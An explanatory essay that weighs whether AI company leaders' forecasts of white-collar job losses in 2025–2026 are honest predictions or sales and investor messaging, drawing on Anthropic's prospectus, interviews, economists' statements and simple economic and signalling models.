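Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26, contains its prospectus, the document that describes the company's business and risks to possible shareholders. The commission doesn't vouch for the prospectus's accuracy, as the cover states. But under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false statement or material omission in it without proving that the company meant to deceive them. People suing over a remark in an interview generally have to show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless, and that they relied on the remark when trading.

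A company usually isn't liable for a sincere opinion that turns out wrong, unless it left out facts that undercut the opinion. American law also protects listed companies' predictions, but this protection doesn't cover initial public offerings. Warnings help a company defend itself, because it is hard for investors to claim they were misled about a danger the company described to them. A boast in a prospectus is therefore better evidence of what a company believes than the same boast on television, while a warning in a prospectus is somewhat weaker evidence.

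Warnings take up 69,800 words of Anthropic's filing, about 30% of the total, and job displacement is among them, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, complains that Anthropic treats such harms only as possible costs to itself. Displacement could presumably cost the company money by leading to new taxes and regulation, or by driving away customers who fear a staff revolt. Amodei's January essay described a much broader harm, a lasting underclass. The filing does mention inequality, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that AI could "concentrate power and wealth both within and between countries".

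Anthropic also warned shareholders that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This suggests that the statements are not only an investor pitch, although companies do get sued over their advertising.

Readers disagree about how candid the document is. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company seeking to go public. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks Anthropic played the dangers down to sound as much like a normal business as possible. Both were writing mostly about catastrophe and extinction, not employment. Still, if Mowshowitz is right, the company made its most alarming claims more quietly when it was selling shares. If alarm helped sell shares, one would expect the opposite. Several executives also softened their tone about jobs before the listings, which raises the same question of whether alarm sells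 shares. They may have done so on legal advice, or because buyers dislike alarm.

The filing's optimistic case depends less on customers' layoffs than the investor reading suggests. By Mowshowitz's account, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic argues that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't. The company told investors that its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research. Its revenue per employee was $6.6 million, compared with $7.2 million at the chipmaker Nvidia and $5.6 million at the server maker Supermicro. Anthropic's figure doesn't prove that AI can replace staff, because the company spends vast sums on other companies' data centres, whose workers don't count as its employees.

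Customers' behaviour is better evidence for investors. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much in total. Half of the Fortune 500 pay it at least $100,000 a year. But Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. If wages make up a fifth of a large company's expenses, its Anthropic bill comes to less than 0.5% of its wage bill. Bajarin commented, "We are so early". An investor can reasonably see room for growth in that number, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic has already captured much of what large employers pay for work.

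As Chakravorti reads the business case, Anthropic makes money by making its customers more productive. He objects that the gains can look larger than they are when nobody counts the cost of checking the AI's work. He says the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. Both would matter to shareholders, because customers who find that checking the output costs as much as producing it will stop paying.

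Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of people "materially affected by our conduct". Workers who lose jobs to Claude seem to belong in that group. Amodei may therefore have a reason to warn about job loss that is unrelated to raising money, though the duty is broad and the company can decide how to meet it.

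OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI is now expected to list next year. Its prospectus will show whether Altman repeats his claim about customer support in a document that shareholders can sue over.

### Employers who speak to their shareholders

Companies that use AI but don't sell it also answer to investors, and their chief executives' statements make more sense as messages to investors than as sales messages. Jim Farley of Ford, for example, has shareholders who would like lower costs. Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents, and it sold shares in New York the following year. In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, told shareholders that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs and that AI tools allowed a smaller team to do more.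 Block's shares rose sharply after the announcement.

Executives will have noticed the jump in Block's share price, but one jump is little evidence of why investors were pleased. Block published its quarterly results on the same day, and cutting two-fifths of the staff saves a lot of money whether or not AI can do their work. To isolate the effect of mentioning AI, a researcher would first subtract the market's movement from each company's, so that a 6% rise on a day when similar shares rose 1% counts as 5%. The researcher would then compare many layoffs that employers blamed on AI with layoffs of similar size that they blamed on something else, leaving out companies with other news that day. If the AI group did better by, say, two percentage points, an employer would have a reason to credit AI for cuts it was making anyway. This comparison would still measure what investors believe about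 AI, not whether it can do the work.

### Where the investor and sales readings part

Both readings depend on the claim that AI can do work employers now pay people for, and one sentence in an interview can serve both audiences. The readings differ on when the claim has to come true. A manager who buys an AI agent this year needs it to resolve cases this year. Investors are paying for future revenue, so a window of one to five years suits them. On timing, Amodei's forecast fits investors better, and Altman's remark that AI could already replace customer-support staff fits employers.

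Employers and investors also differ on who should keep the money saved on wages. Employers want the AI to be cheap so that they keep most of it, while investors want the vendor to charge as much as it can. A vendor can't honestly promise the same savings to both groups, but it can avoid the conflict by talking about how much work AI will do without mentioning the price.

The readings also lead to different predictions about workers' anger. That anger can quickly reduce usage-based sales, but shareholders may tolerate it for longer if they think employers will keep buying, and may become nervous only when it reaches legislators or the courts.

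## The case that the statements are honest forecasts

Amodei says he talks about job losses because he expects them and wants people to have time to prepare. In the May 2025 interview, he told Axios that the companies building AI "have a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". He hoped to jar the government and his fellow AI executives into action. The reporters wrote that other leading AI executives had privately told them they shared his fear. These private remarks are some evidence of sincerity, since they do little to sell AI, although the reporters neither named nor quoted the executives.

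Amodei had spent that same day on stage promoting what his newest model could do. He acknowledged the contradiction and said workers were "already a little bit better off" if the warning reached them.

Two months later he reacted angrily on a podcast to being called a "doomer" (Fortune, 2025). He said one reason he wants AI to speed up medicine is that his father died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later. Someone who wants the technology to advance quickly has little reason to invent a fear that might slow it down. But a reputation for worrying can also be useful. When Amodei pitched Anthropic's shares in November 2026, at an event hosted by one of the banks selling them, he told the audience "We're very paranoid" about safety (Digital Journal, *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*, 2026).

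His most direct answer to the marketing charge came in June 2026, in Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. When the interviewer, Emily Chang, told him that critics called his warnings "doom marketing", he replied, "The idea that this is cheap marketing is itself cheap marketing." He blamed social media for circulating three-second clips from a year earlier, and said that in every interview he also discusses tax policy and where new jobs might come from. Chang asked whether he still expected half of entry-level office jobs to go. He said he didn't know exactly, but his concern was of the same order.

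Amodei has a point about the clips. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI 'doom marketing' critics* (2026). Amodei had forecast the loss of half of *entry-level white-collar* jobs, a much smaller number. But his own wording has also changed. In the January 2026 essay, which Axios quotes, he wrote that AI "will disrupt" 50% of those jobs over one to five years, and a disrupted job may still exist. He had first given the one-to-five-year window eight months earlier, and it isn't clear whether he meant it to start again with the essay. These ambiguities make his forecast hard to check, even if it is sincere.

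Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder who studies the inner workings of AI models, gave a similar warning at the Vatican on May 25, 2026, at the presentation of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), he called it "a real possibility that AI will displace human labor at very large scale". He said that supporting displaced workers would then be a moral duty, and that sharing the gains between countries would be a harder problem, because a few wealthy countries develop the technology and no mechanism exists for sharing the gains with the rest. He conceded that commercial pressure and ambition influence every leading AI company, including Anthropic, however sincere its staff are, and he asked for outside critics. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* reports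 that Altman withdrew some of his own forecasts that same week.

### Proposals that would cost Anthropic money

In the 2025 interview Amodei suggested a "token tax", under which perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model would go to the government for redistribution. "Obviously, that's not in my economic interest," he said. On Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, a 3% tax would have come to about $490 million. But every vendor would owe the tax, so it would not put Anthropic at a disadvantage to its rivals, and all of them could pass some of it on to customers. The proposal also costs Anthropic nothing unless a legislature acts on it.

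The company's pledges are firmer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay's remedies, which include large-scale giving, more valuable than its warnings. Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth, and employees have pledged shares that the company promises to match. In a passage of the essay that cyanbane quotes, Amodei writes that those leading the AI boom "should be willing to give away both their wealth and their power". The pledges commit real money, but the people making them still benefit from a high share price, which determines how much they can give.

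Anthropic also publishes evidence that is awkward for its chief executive. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, which Fortune (2026) described as being in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings. A company that only wanted to frighten employers into buying would not have published that. The timing weakens this argument somewhat, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to a nervous public and might have welcomed a reassuring finding.

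### Extrapolating from the exponential

Amodei's forecast rests on "the exponential", his term for the steady, compounding improvement of AI models. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he called this improvement the real thing and dismissed "AGI" and "superintelligence" as meaningless terms that sound like marketing. People misjudge such a trend because for years nothing seems to happen and then a great deal happens at once. The January essay, as quoted by Lockwood, describes "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the swings in public mood. Amodei writes that if the trend continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years. He grants that this "is not certain", but notes that the trend has held for a decade.

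The method has a decent record of predicting what AI can do. At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and perhaps nearly all of it within a year. That was probably too early for the whole industry. But by the time of the Bloomberg film, Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said the agent had written all of his code for at least six months and almost all of his team's.

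Cherny still had a team, however. Amodei told Chang that AI was making programmers more productive even though it wrote nearly all the code, and that he was only starting to see people for whom this was no longer true. He had correctly forecast what the software would do, but his forecast about employment depends on further assumptions that his accuracy about coding doesn't support.

He allows for some of this. In the essay he expects AI to be more capable than everyone in one to two years, but to disrupt only half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years. Kahn's article attributes the gap to slow *diffusion*, meaning that companies take time to adopt a technology and rearrange their work around it.

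### The economists' warning of July 2026

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a four-sentence joint statement on July 13, 2026 (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The signatories write that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They list "large-scale job displacement" among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to start building institutions now to steer AI towards complementing people.

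Nearly 2,000 people signed the economists' warning within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). They ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to the historian Niall Ferguson and the economist Tyler Cowen on the right. The Decoder also names Joseph Stiglitz and former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke as signatories. Most of these people seem to have little to gain from selling AI to employers.

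Some signatories do work for companies that sell AI. BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026) lists OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar, Jeff Dean of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Korinek, one of the organisers, had joined Anthropic's economics team in March. The statement therefore isn't wholly independent of the companies whose claims it seems to support, though this doesn't discredit the other signatures.

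It also supports less than Amodei claims. It gives no number for jobs lost, and it covers ten years, while his forecast covers at most five. Axios attributes the broad agreement to the text being "tight and vague". A month earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* had asked 16 leading economists a narrower question. Half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected growth, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, interviewed seven experts for a podcast series and writes in Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* that most of them doubted mass long-term unemployment. Independent sources therefore give good support for preparing but rather little for the forecast that half of a class of jobs will disappear by 2030.

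Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, signed for a reason even more critical of the AI companies. He wrote that their pursuit of AI with general human abilities is "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". If he is right, an executive who predicts displacement may be honestly describing what the company is trying to do.

John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution, who favours free markets, objected that the signatories want policymakers to act "before they have any idea what they're doing". His objection also answers Amodei's question, "Well, what if they're right?" That question is a good argument for preparing if preparation does little harm and being caught unprepared does a lot. Cochrane thinks preparing could do great harm, because governments that try to steer a young technology may cripple it. His objection doesn't rule out collecting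 better data on employment, but it might rule out a heavy tax on AI.

### Sincere but mistaken, or harmful

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on the methods behind modern AI and used to lead AI research at Meta, accepts little of Amodei's forecast. In *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026), he advises people to listen to economists rather than chief executives, who gain when people think their products are powerful. He says some high school students are depressed because they've read that AI will take their jobs and then end humanity. A Gallup poll found that 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt anxious or angry about AI, up from 22% a year earlier, but no study has separated the effect of executives' warnings from everything else young people hear. LeCun also stands to gain if people think the language models that Anthropic and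 OpenAI sell have limits, because he has since founded a company to build AI on a different design.

Huang accuses Amodei of confusing tasks with jobs. By that argument, a radiologist's job is to diagnose patients, and reading scans is one task within it. In a clip that Chang played, Huang added that anyone who says AI is wiping out jobs "is scaring people". Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, so fear that leads to regulation or fewer data centres would hurt it. Amodei has also campaigned against selling advanced chips to China, a market Nvidia wants. But Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, so Huang also had reason to want Anthropic's products to look powerful. At the White House in the autumn of 2026, Huang questioned Amodei about his warnings, according to *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026).

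Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, has argued since 2023 that fears of mass unemployment rest on the lump-of-labour fallacy, the assumption that there is a fixed amount of work. His firm has backed AI companies that need customers now and will need light regulation later.

Mark Pincus, who founded the games company Zynga, has a kinder explanation. He told Axios that the people building AI are "so close to it" that "they lose perspective". This seems plausible for programmers, who work in the field where AI has advanced furthest and where a machine can often check the result by running it. They may assume that other offices work the same way. But this is a guess about psychology, and being close to the technology also lets its builders see early what is coming. Pincus is close to the industry himself, as he invests in OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and Altman supplied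 a blurb for the book he was promoting.

### From automated tasks to lost jobs

An ordinary economic disagreement underlies these disputes about motive. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, attribute the range of forecasts to different assumptions about how fast AI improves and spreads, how well it substitutes for people, and how well firms and workers adapt. Even if AI can do most of the tasks in an occupation, jobs disappear only if employers reorganise, demand grows too little to absorb the labour saved, and people find few new tasks.

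Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amodei cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a system limits its overall speed. If AI takes over a share *p* of a job and needs no supervision, each person can handle 1/(1 − *p*) times as much work. That is 2.5 times as much at 60%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Supervision lowers these figures. If checking the AI's work takes a tenth of the time people used to spend doing it, the gain at 90% drops from ten times to about five.

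The employer then has to reorganise before it can cut any jobs. If ten people each save 60% of their time, the firm still needs all ten until it gives the remaining work of six to the other four. That is fairly easy in a call centre, where any agent can take any case, but harder where each person has their own clients or the law requires a licensed professional. Huang's distinction between tasks and jobs applies here, as does Andreessen's argument that regulation will keep AI out of much of health care and education.

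In the earlier customer-support example, the company would need 250,000 cases a year instead of 100,000 to keep all ten people busy. Demand would have to rise by 150% in response to a 48% fall in the cost per case.

Economists measure this response with the *elasticity of demand*, ε. When ε is 1, halving the price doubles the quantity people buy. If AI is free and multiplies output per person by *A*, and firms pass on the whole saving, employment changes by a factor of *A* to the power (ε − 1). If *A* is 10, employment falls by about two-thirds with an elasticity of 0.5 and roughly triples with an elasticity of 1.5. The support company has to pay for the AI, so it needs an elasticity of about 1.4, rather than 1, to avoid cuts. Its elasticity is probably lower than that, since parcels don't go missing more often when complaints become cheaper to answer. Demand for software is more likely to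 grow enough to avoid cuts, because companies want a great deal of software that they can't currently afford.

Amodei also mentioned this effect, calling it the Jevons paradox. The nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in more places. Amodei cautioned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies, so demand may not catch up in time. He also has a more basic reason to doubt that extra demand will save jobs, which is that it employs people only while some part of the work still needs them. As *p* approaches 100%, the AI does the additional work too, however much demand grows.

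New tasks could still make up for lost jobs. CNN (2025) quotes the entrepreneur Mark Cuban's reply to Amodei that the United States once had more than two million secretaries, and that new companies would raise total employment again. LeCun likewise sees "nothing qualitatively different" about AI. According to Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei accepts that there is no fixed amount of work, and he accepts the standard example of farming, which once employed most Americans. But he argues that AI covers so many kinds of mental work at once that a clerk who loses one office job can't easily move to another. He also argues that companies fix each model's weaknesses in the next one, so the tasks left to people keep shrinking. He told Chang that physical work, jobs built on human contact and directing AIs might remain, but he didn't know "how thin versus how thick" that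 last role would be.

Economists reply that even if AI could do everything better than people, there would still be work for people as long as computing power is limited, because it would make sense to use that power where it is most valuable and leave the rest to people. This principle, called *comparative advantage*, does not guarantee any particular wage. Amodei argues in the essay that wages could be very low if AI is thousands of times more productive than people.

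| What job loss requires | Why Amodei expects it | Who disputes it |
|---|---|---|
| AI can do nearly all of a job's tasks | Capability has risen steadily for a decade | LeCun, who sees another set of tools |
| Employers reorganise and cut posts | Savings are large, though adoption is slow | Huang, because a job is more than its tasks; Andreessen, because regulation blocks it |
| Demand grows too little or too late | AI moves faster than markets adjust | Andreessen and Cuban, who expect growth to create work |
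| People find few new tasks | AI learns the new tasks as well | LeCun, Cuban and Pincus, who expect new kinds of work |

An economist at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research, a labour research centre, told CNN that Amodei's scenario was "wildly unprecedented". Computers reshaped office work in the 1980s and 1990s, yet labour productivity grew by only 2 to 3%, while Amodei was imagining an economy growing at 10% with a fifth of people out of work. That precedent is a good reason to start from a low probability, but it can't settle whether AI will follow the same path, because no earlier office machine could also learn the jobs that workers moved to next. The speed of change also matters. American farming lost its workers over more than a century, so many farmers' children took other jobs. If AI changed office work that much in five years, it would mostly affect people already in those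 jobs, and the new companies Cuban predicts might come too late for them.

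## What place, timing and cost reveal about the intended audience

An executive who predicts job losses to sell AI would probably do so mostly where buyers are listening, while one who wants to impress shareholders would probably do so mostly when the company is raising money. An executive who believes the forecast would probably tell every audience roughly the same thing and change it only when the evidence changes.

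### Where the executives spoke

The table sorts the main statements by audience. Altman's statements, which often mix warning and reassurance, appear under whichever he stressed.

| Main audience | Warnings of job loss | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Altman at the Federal Reserve's conference for banks, July 2025 | Amodei at Anthropic's finance event, May 2026; Altman at Commonwealth Bank's conference, May 2026 |
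| Investors | Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase and Jack Dorsey of Block, both February 2026 | None |
| Press and public | Zuckerberg, January 2025; Amodei, May and November 2025; Suleyman, February 2026; Altman at Stanford, October 2026 | Altman on *The Tonight Show*, December 2025; Suleyman on a podcast, June 2026 |
| Governments and civil society | Olah at the Vatican, May 2026; Amodei's policy essay, June 2026 | Altman in New Delhi, February 2026 |

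The AI developers gave most of their warnings to journalists, the public or governments, while employers gave the warnings to investors. *Jamie Dimon says society should start preparing for AI job displacement* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Dimon told investors at a company event that businesses and governments needed to prepare now. Dimon and Dorsey both run companies that buy AI. None of these statements was testimony to a legislature.

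Amodei and Altman both played down job losses at the two events in spring 2026 that centred on business customers, which counts against the simplest version of the sales argument. But a press interview can reach buyers too, as one article did at John Battelle's board meeting. The public record also leaves out private sales meetings, where a vendor can show a manager how many jobs its product would replace. The table therefore gives decent evidence about the headline forecasts but hardly any about everyday selling.

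### The reversal of May and June 2026

Amodei softened his message first, on May 5, 2026, at an Anthropic event about financial services in Lower Manhattan, where he shared a stage with Dimon for the first time. He said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10%, which "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. He kept his caveat about how fast AI is moving. Both men supported government-funded retraining, though Dimon conceded that the US program for workers hurt by the NAFTA trade agreement had failed.

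Anthropic was selling at the same event. Fortune (2026) describes the launch of AI agents for financial firms and a joint venture that gives Anthropic access to companies owned by some of the world's largest private equity firms. Amodei was harsher about software companies, saying some might "go bust", according to The Star's *Anthropic deepens finance push as CEO Amodei warns of software disruption* (2026). Bankers would find that easier to hear than a forecast of job losses among their own staff.

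Altman went further on May 26, when he spoke to Matt Comyn, chief executive of Commonwealth Bank of Australia, at the opening of the bank's Accelerate AI conference in Sydney (Cyber Daily, *Altman says AI won’t create a job apocalypse*, 2026). According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), he said OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then, and said he was "delighted to be wrong".

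The bank is an OpenAI customer. Investing.com's *OpenAI signs multi-year partnership with Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (2025) reported the deal in August 2025. In December, OpenAI's *Commonwealth Bank of Australia builds AI fluency at scale* (2025) described a rollout of ChatGPT Enterprise, the business version, to nearly 50,000 of the bank's employees, so Comyn had bought the product for almost his whole staff. The bank, which had reversed some AI-related job cuts in 2025, also had employees to reassure.

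Altman's main explanation was a personal experiment. He had let an AI answer his Slack messages and emails, with the replies labelled as AI, then gone back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. That is thin evidence about office work. People who write to the head of OpenAI want his attention in particular, whereas a customer reporting a lost parcel mostly wants it found. Ten months earlier, Altman had said AI would take over customer support completely.

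Altman retreated less than the headlines suggested. In Sydney he mainly withdrew an expectation about how much would have happened by 2026. He said the risk had been worth discussing and "it still may" come about. In June 2025 he had said on his brother's podcast that many jobs would go but people would always find new things to do (Rogelberg, 2026, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs*).

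He also rejected the jobs apocalypse that "some of the companies in our space advocate or talk about", probably a criticism of Anthropic. The two companies compete for the same business customers, and reassurance can also be a sales message, because a bank choosing between them may prefer the one whose chief executive isn't frightening its staff.

Suleyman followed in June. Asked about his February forecast on the technology podcast *Decoder*, he replied that he had said "tasks", CXM World's *Microsoft AI Boss Dials Back Prediction* reports. He was right, but he now expected AI to help office workers complete tasks, according to Mousicos, which is a weaker claim than his original "fully automated". Shortly before, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had used a product event, the company's developer conference, to suggest treating AI agents like human employees, according to Windows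 Central's *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears*.

Anthropic's Chris Olah did not soften his warning, which he gave at the Vatican the day before Altman spoke in Sydney. Axios described the heads of the AI companies as "splitting into warring camps". Amodei softened his message for about five weeks, then wrote in a June policy essay that AI might well cause large, lasting job losses even if governments and companies tried to cushion them, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). He added that this might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking. In the same essay he said Anthropic aimed to help customers find new revenue and get more from their existing staff, rather than merely cut labour costs.

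### Listings, public opinion and new evidence

Rogelberg discusses the two reversals alongside the companies' planned stock market listings. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was reportedly weeks from confidentially filing to go public, and Reuters had reported that it might seek a valuation of $1 trillion and raise at least $60 billion. If alarm about jobs attracts investors, Altman had reason to sound alarmed then, but he sounded reassuring instead.

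Alarm may appeal to investors in private companies, who are betting on enormous growth, but put off investors in public companies, who worry about regulation. Steve Dowling, who co-hosts a podcast on corporate communication, told Axios that the executives' talk is "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego, too". That seems reasonable, but the claim that both the alarm and the calm are messages to investors can't be tested unless whoever makes it says in advance which one to expect.

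Anthropic's behaviour doesn't fit the listing explanation well. Amodei published his June essay the same month the company filed confidentially. In September, two months before its shares began trading, Anthropic set out how the US job market could change under three levels of AI disruption (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). The one-in-five figure in the headline covers four years. If entry-level posts make up a quarter of white-collar jobs, Amodei's original forecast meant losing one in eight, so the newer figure is no milder. However, a scenario commits a company to less than a forecast does.

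Anthropic's prospectus also listed job displacement among its risks. The IPO still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The warnings either didn't put investors off or mattered less to them than the company's growth.

Public opinion may also have led executives to soften their statements. Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* cites a CBS News and YouGov poll of 2,287 people from August 2026, in which 61% of US adults expected AI to mean fewer economic opportunities for most people and 21% expected more. In a Pew survey of 3,488 adults in June, 73% of those under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. Both polls came after Altman and Amodei had softened their statements, so they can't show that opinion turned first. The results may also partly reflect the executives' earlier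 warnings.

Employers also became more careful. Etsy, the online marketplace, said that its 220 job cuts in August "weren't driven by AI", but added that AI was changing the skills it needs. Microsoft said much the same about 4,800 roles it cut in July. Microsoft sells AI to employers and could have presented those cuts as evidence that its products can replace staff, but it didn't. The denial may also simply have been true.

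New evidence could explain the change, without either man tailoring his message to an audience. By May 2026 ChatGPT had been available for three and a half years, and Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, which had found no significant change in the mix of occupations. Altman had expected visible losses by then, so he had an honest reason to change his mind. Amodei had much less reason, because his forecast covered one to five years and that period had only just begun. Both might have been sincere when Altman retreated and Amodei wavered and then repeated himself. Lichtenberg leaves open whether Amodei had learned something or had found the old message too damaging, at a time when Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon.

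### After the reversal

In October 2026, Altman told students at Stanford's business school that AI would entirely handle "wide swaths" of current jobs, at least as people do them today, but that the change would come more slowly than many people expect (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*). This is compatible with what he said in Sydney, though someone reading the two headlines would think he had reversed himself again.

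The Stanford interview contains a sales message for founders rather than for employers who want to cut staff. Altman said that many companies built on OpenAI's technology would become much bigger than OpenAI, and urged the students to try something new. Such companies would pay OpenAI for its models. The prospect of upheaval makes starting a company look more attractive and a traditional career look less safe.

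Amodei kept warning about job loss after Anthropic went public. In early December he said that employment risks could slow the introduction of AI in the United States, though he opposed a pause by the US industry alone, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace*. A chief executive doesn't obviously gain by telling new shareholders that his product might reach customers more slowly.

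### Whether launches explain the timing

Amodei gave his most famous warning on a day when he had been promoting a new model, and his softer version on the day Anthropic launched its finance agents. This timing could be coincidence, because AI companies launch things so often. If a company announces a major model, product or funding round every two months, about 15 days in every 60 fall within a week of an announcement. A critic who counted any statement in that window as suspicious would flag a quarter of randomly timed statements, and would flag three or more out of six about 17% of the time.

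Reporters also tend to get interviews when a company has something to announce, and they ask about jobs whether or not the executive wants to discuss them. A launch might therefore explain why Amodei was talking that day, but not why he was alarming on one launch day and soothing on the other. The timing of the statements has no obvious link to legislation either, although Amodei wrote his June essay with governments in mind.

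### How much to believe an interested speaker

A self-interested statement can still be evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will soon eliminate many office jobs, and a vendor's chief executive then says that it will. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how much more likely the executive would be to say this if it were true than if it were false.

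| | Cheap to say | Costly to say |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of saying it if true | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of saying it if false | 60% | 10% |
| Out of 100 cases, true and said | 24 | 12 |
| Out of 100 cases, false and said | 42 | 7 |
| Chance that it's true, once said | 24 of 66, or 36% | 12 of 19, or 63% |

An executive with little to lose by making a statement would probably make it whether or not it were true, so hearing it raises a reader's belief that it is true only from 30% to 36%. If the executive has a lot to lose, they would rarely make the statement unless it were true, and the reader's belief rises to 63%. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often executives make such statements when they are false.

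Critics who treat a sales motive as a refutation are mistaken, because showing that an executive has a motive doesn't make the claim less likely. If a vendor would say the same thing whether or not it was true, the statement isn't evidence either way, and a reader who thought the claim 30% likely has no reason to change that estimate. Lowering it requires other evidence, such as payroll data.

Agreement among executives is also weaker evidence than it appears. Three independent statements that carried little risk for the speakers would raise belief from 30% to about 50%. But Altman, Amodei and Suleyman have similar incentives and watch the same technology, so their forecasts are far from independent, and the figure is probably closer to 36%.

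Reassurance should be discounted in the same way. If a vendor that wants to calm the public would say "no jobs apocalypse" 60% of the time when one was coming and 80% of the time when one wasn't, the statement should lower a reader's belief that one is coming only from 30% to about 24%. Readers who dismissed Altman's warnings in 2025 because he was selling something have the same reason to be wary of what he told a customer's conference in 2026.

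### Cheap talk

Economists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify at the time. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver knows only that every value in that range is equally likely. The sender makes a statement, and the receiver then chooses an action. The receiver wants the action to match the number, while the sender wants it to be higher by a fixed amount *b*, the bias. In the model's best-known example, each side loses the square of the distance between the action taken and the action it wants.

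The sender can't credibly give an exact figure. If the receiver believed exact figures, the sender would add *b* to each one, and the receiver, knowing this, would stop believing them. Broad categories can still be credible, because claiming the next category up would move the receiver further than the sender wants. The number of categories, *N*, must satisfy 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

Suppose the value is the share of entry-level office jobs that AI will eliminate by 2030, and the speaker wants listeners to overestimate it by ten percentage points. Then *b* is 0.1, and the speaker can convey only whether the share is "small" or "large", with the dividing line at 30%. A listener should guess 15% after hearing "small" and 65% after hearing "large". If the true share is exactly 30%, the speaker wants the listener to believe 40%, which is halfway between those guesses, so either word serves equally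 well. If the bias is 25 points or more, the speaker can't convey anything about the share.

By this reasoning, a listener should infer from "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" that Amodei expects large losses, and should learn very little more from the word "half". But the model assumes that the speaker knows the truth, and Amodei is guessing about the future. It also assumes that listeners know the size of the speaker's bias, and people disagree about that.

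Public forecasts also carry some risk for the executives who make them. Employers, their staff and legislators all hear the same interview, so an exaggeration that pleases one group may anger another. Amodei and Suleyman took a further risk by giving dates, because they will look foolish if nothing happens by then.

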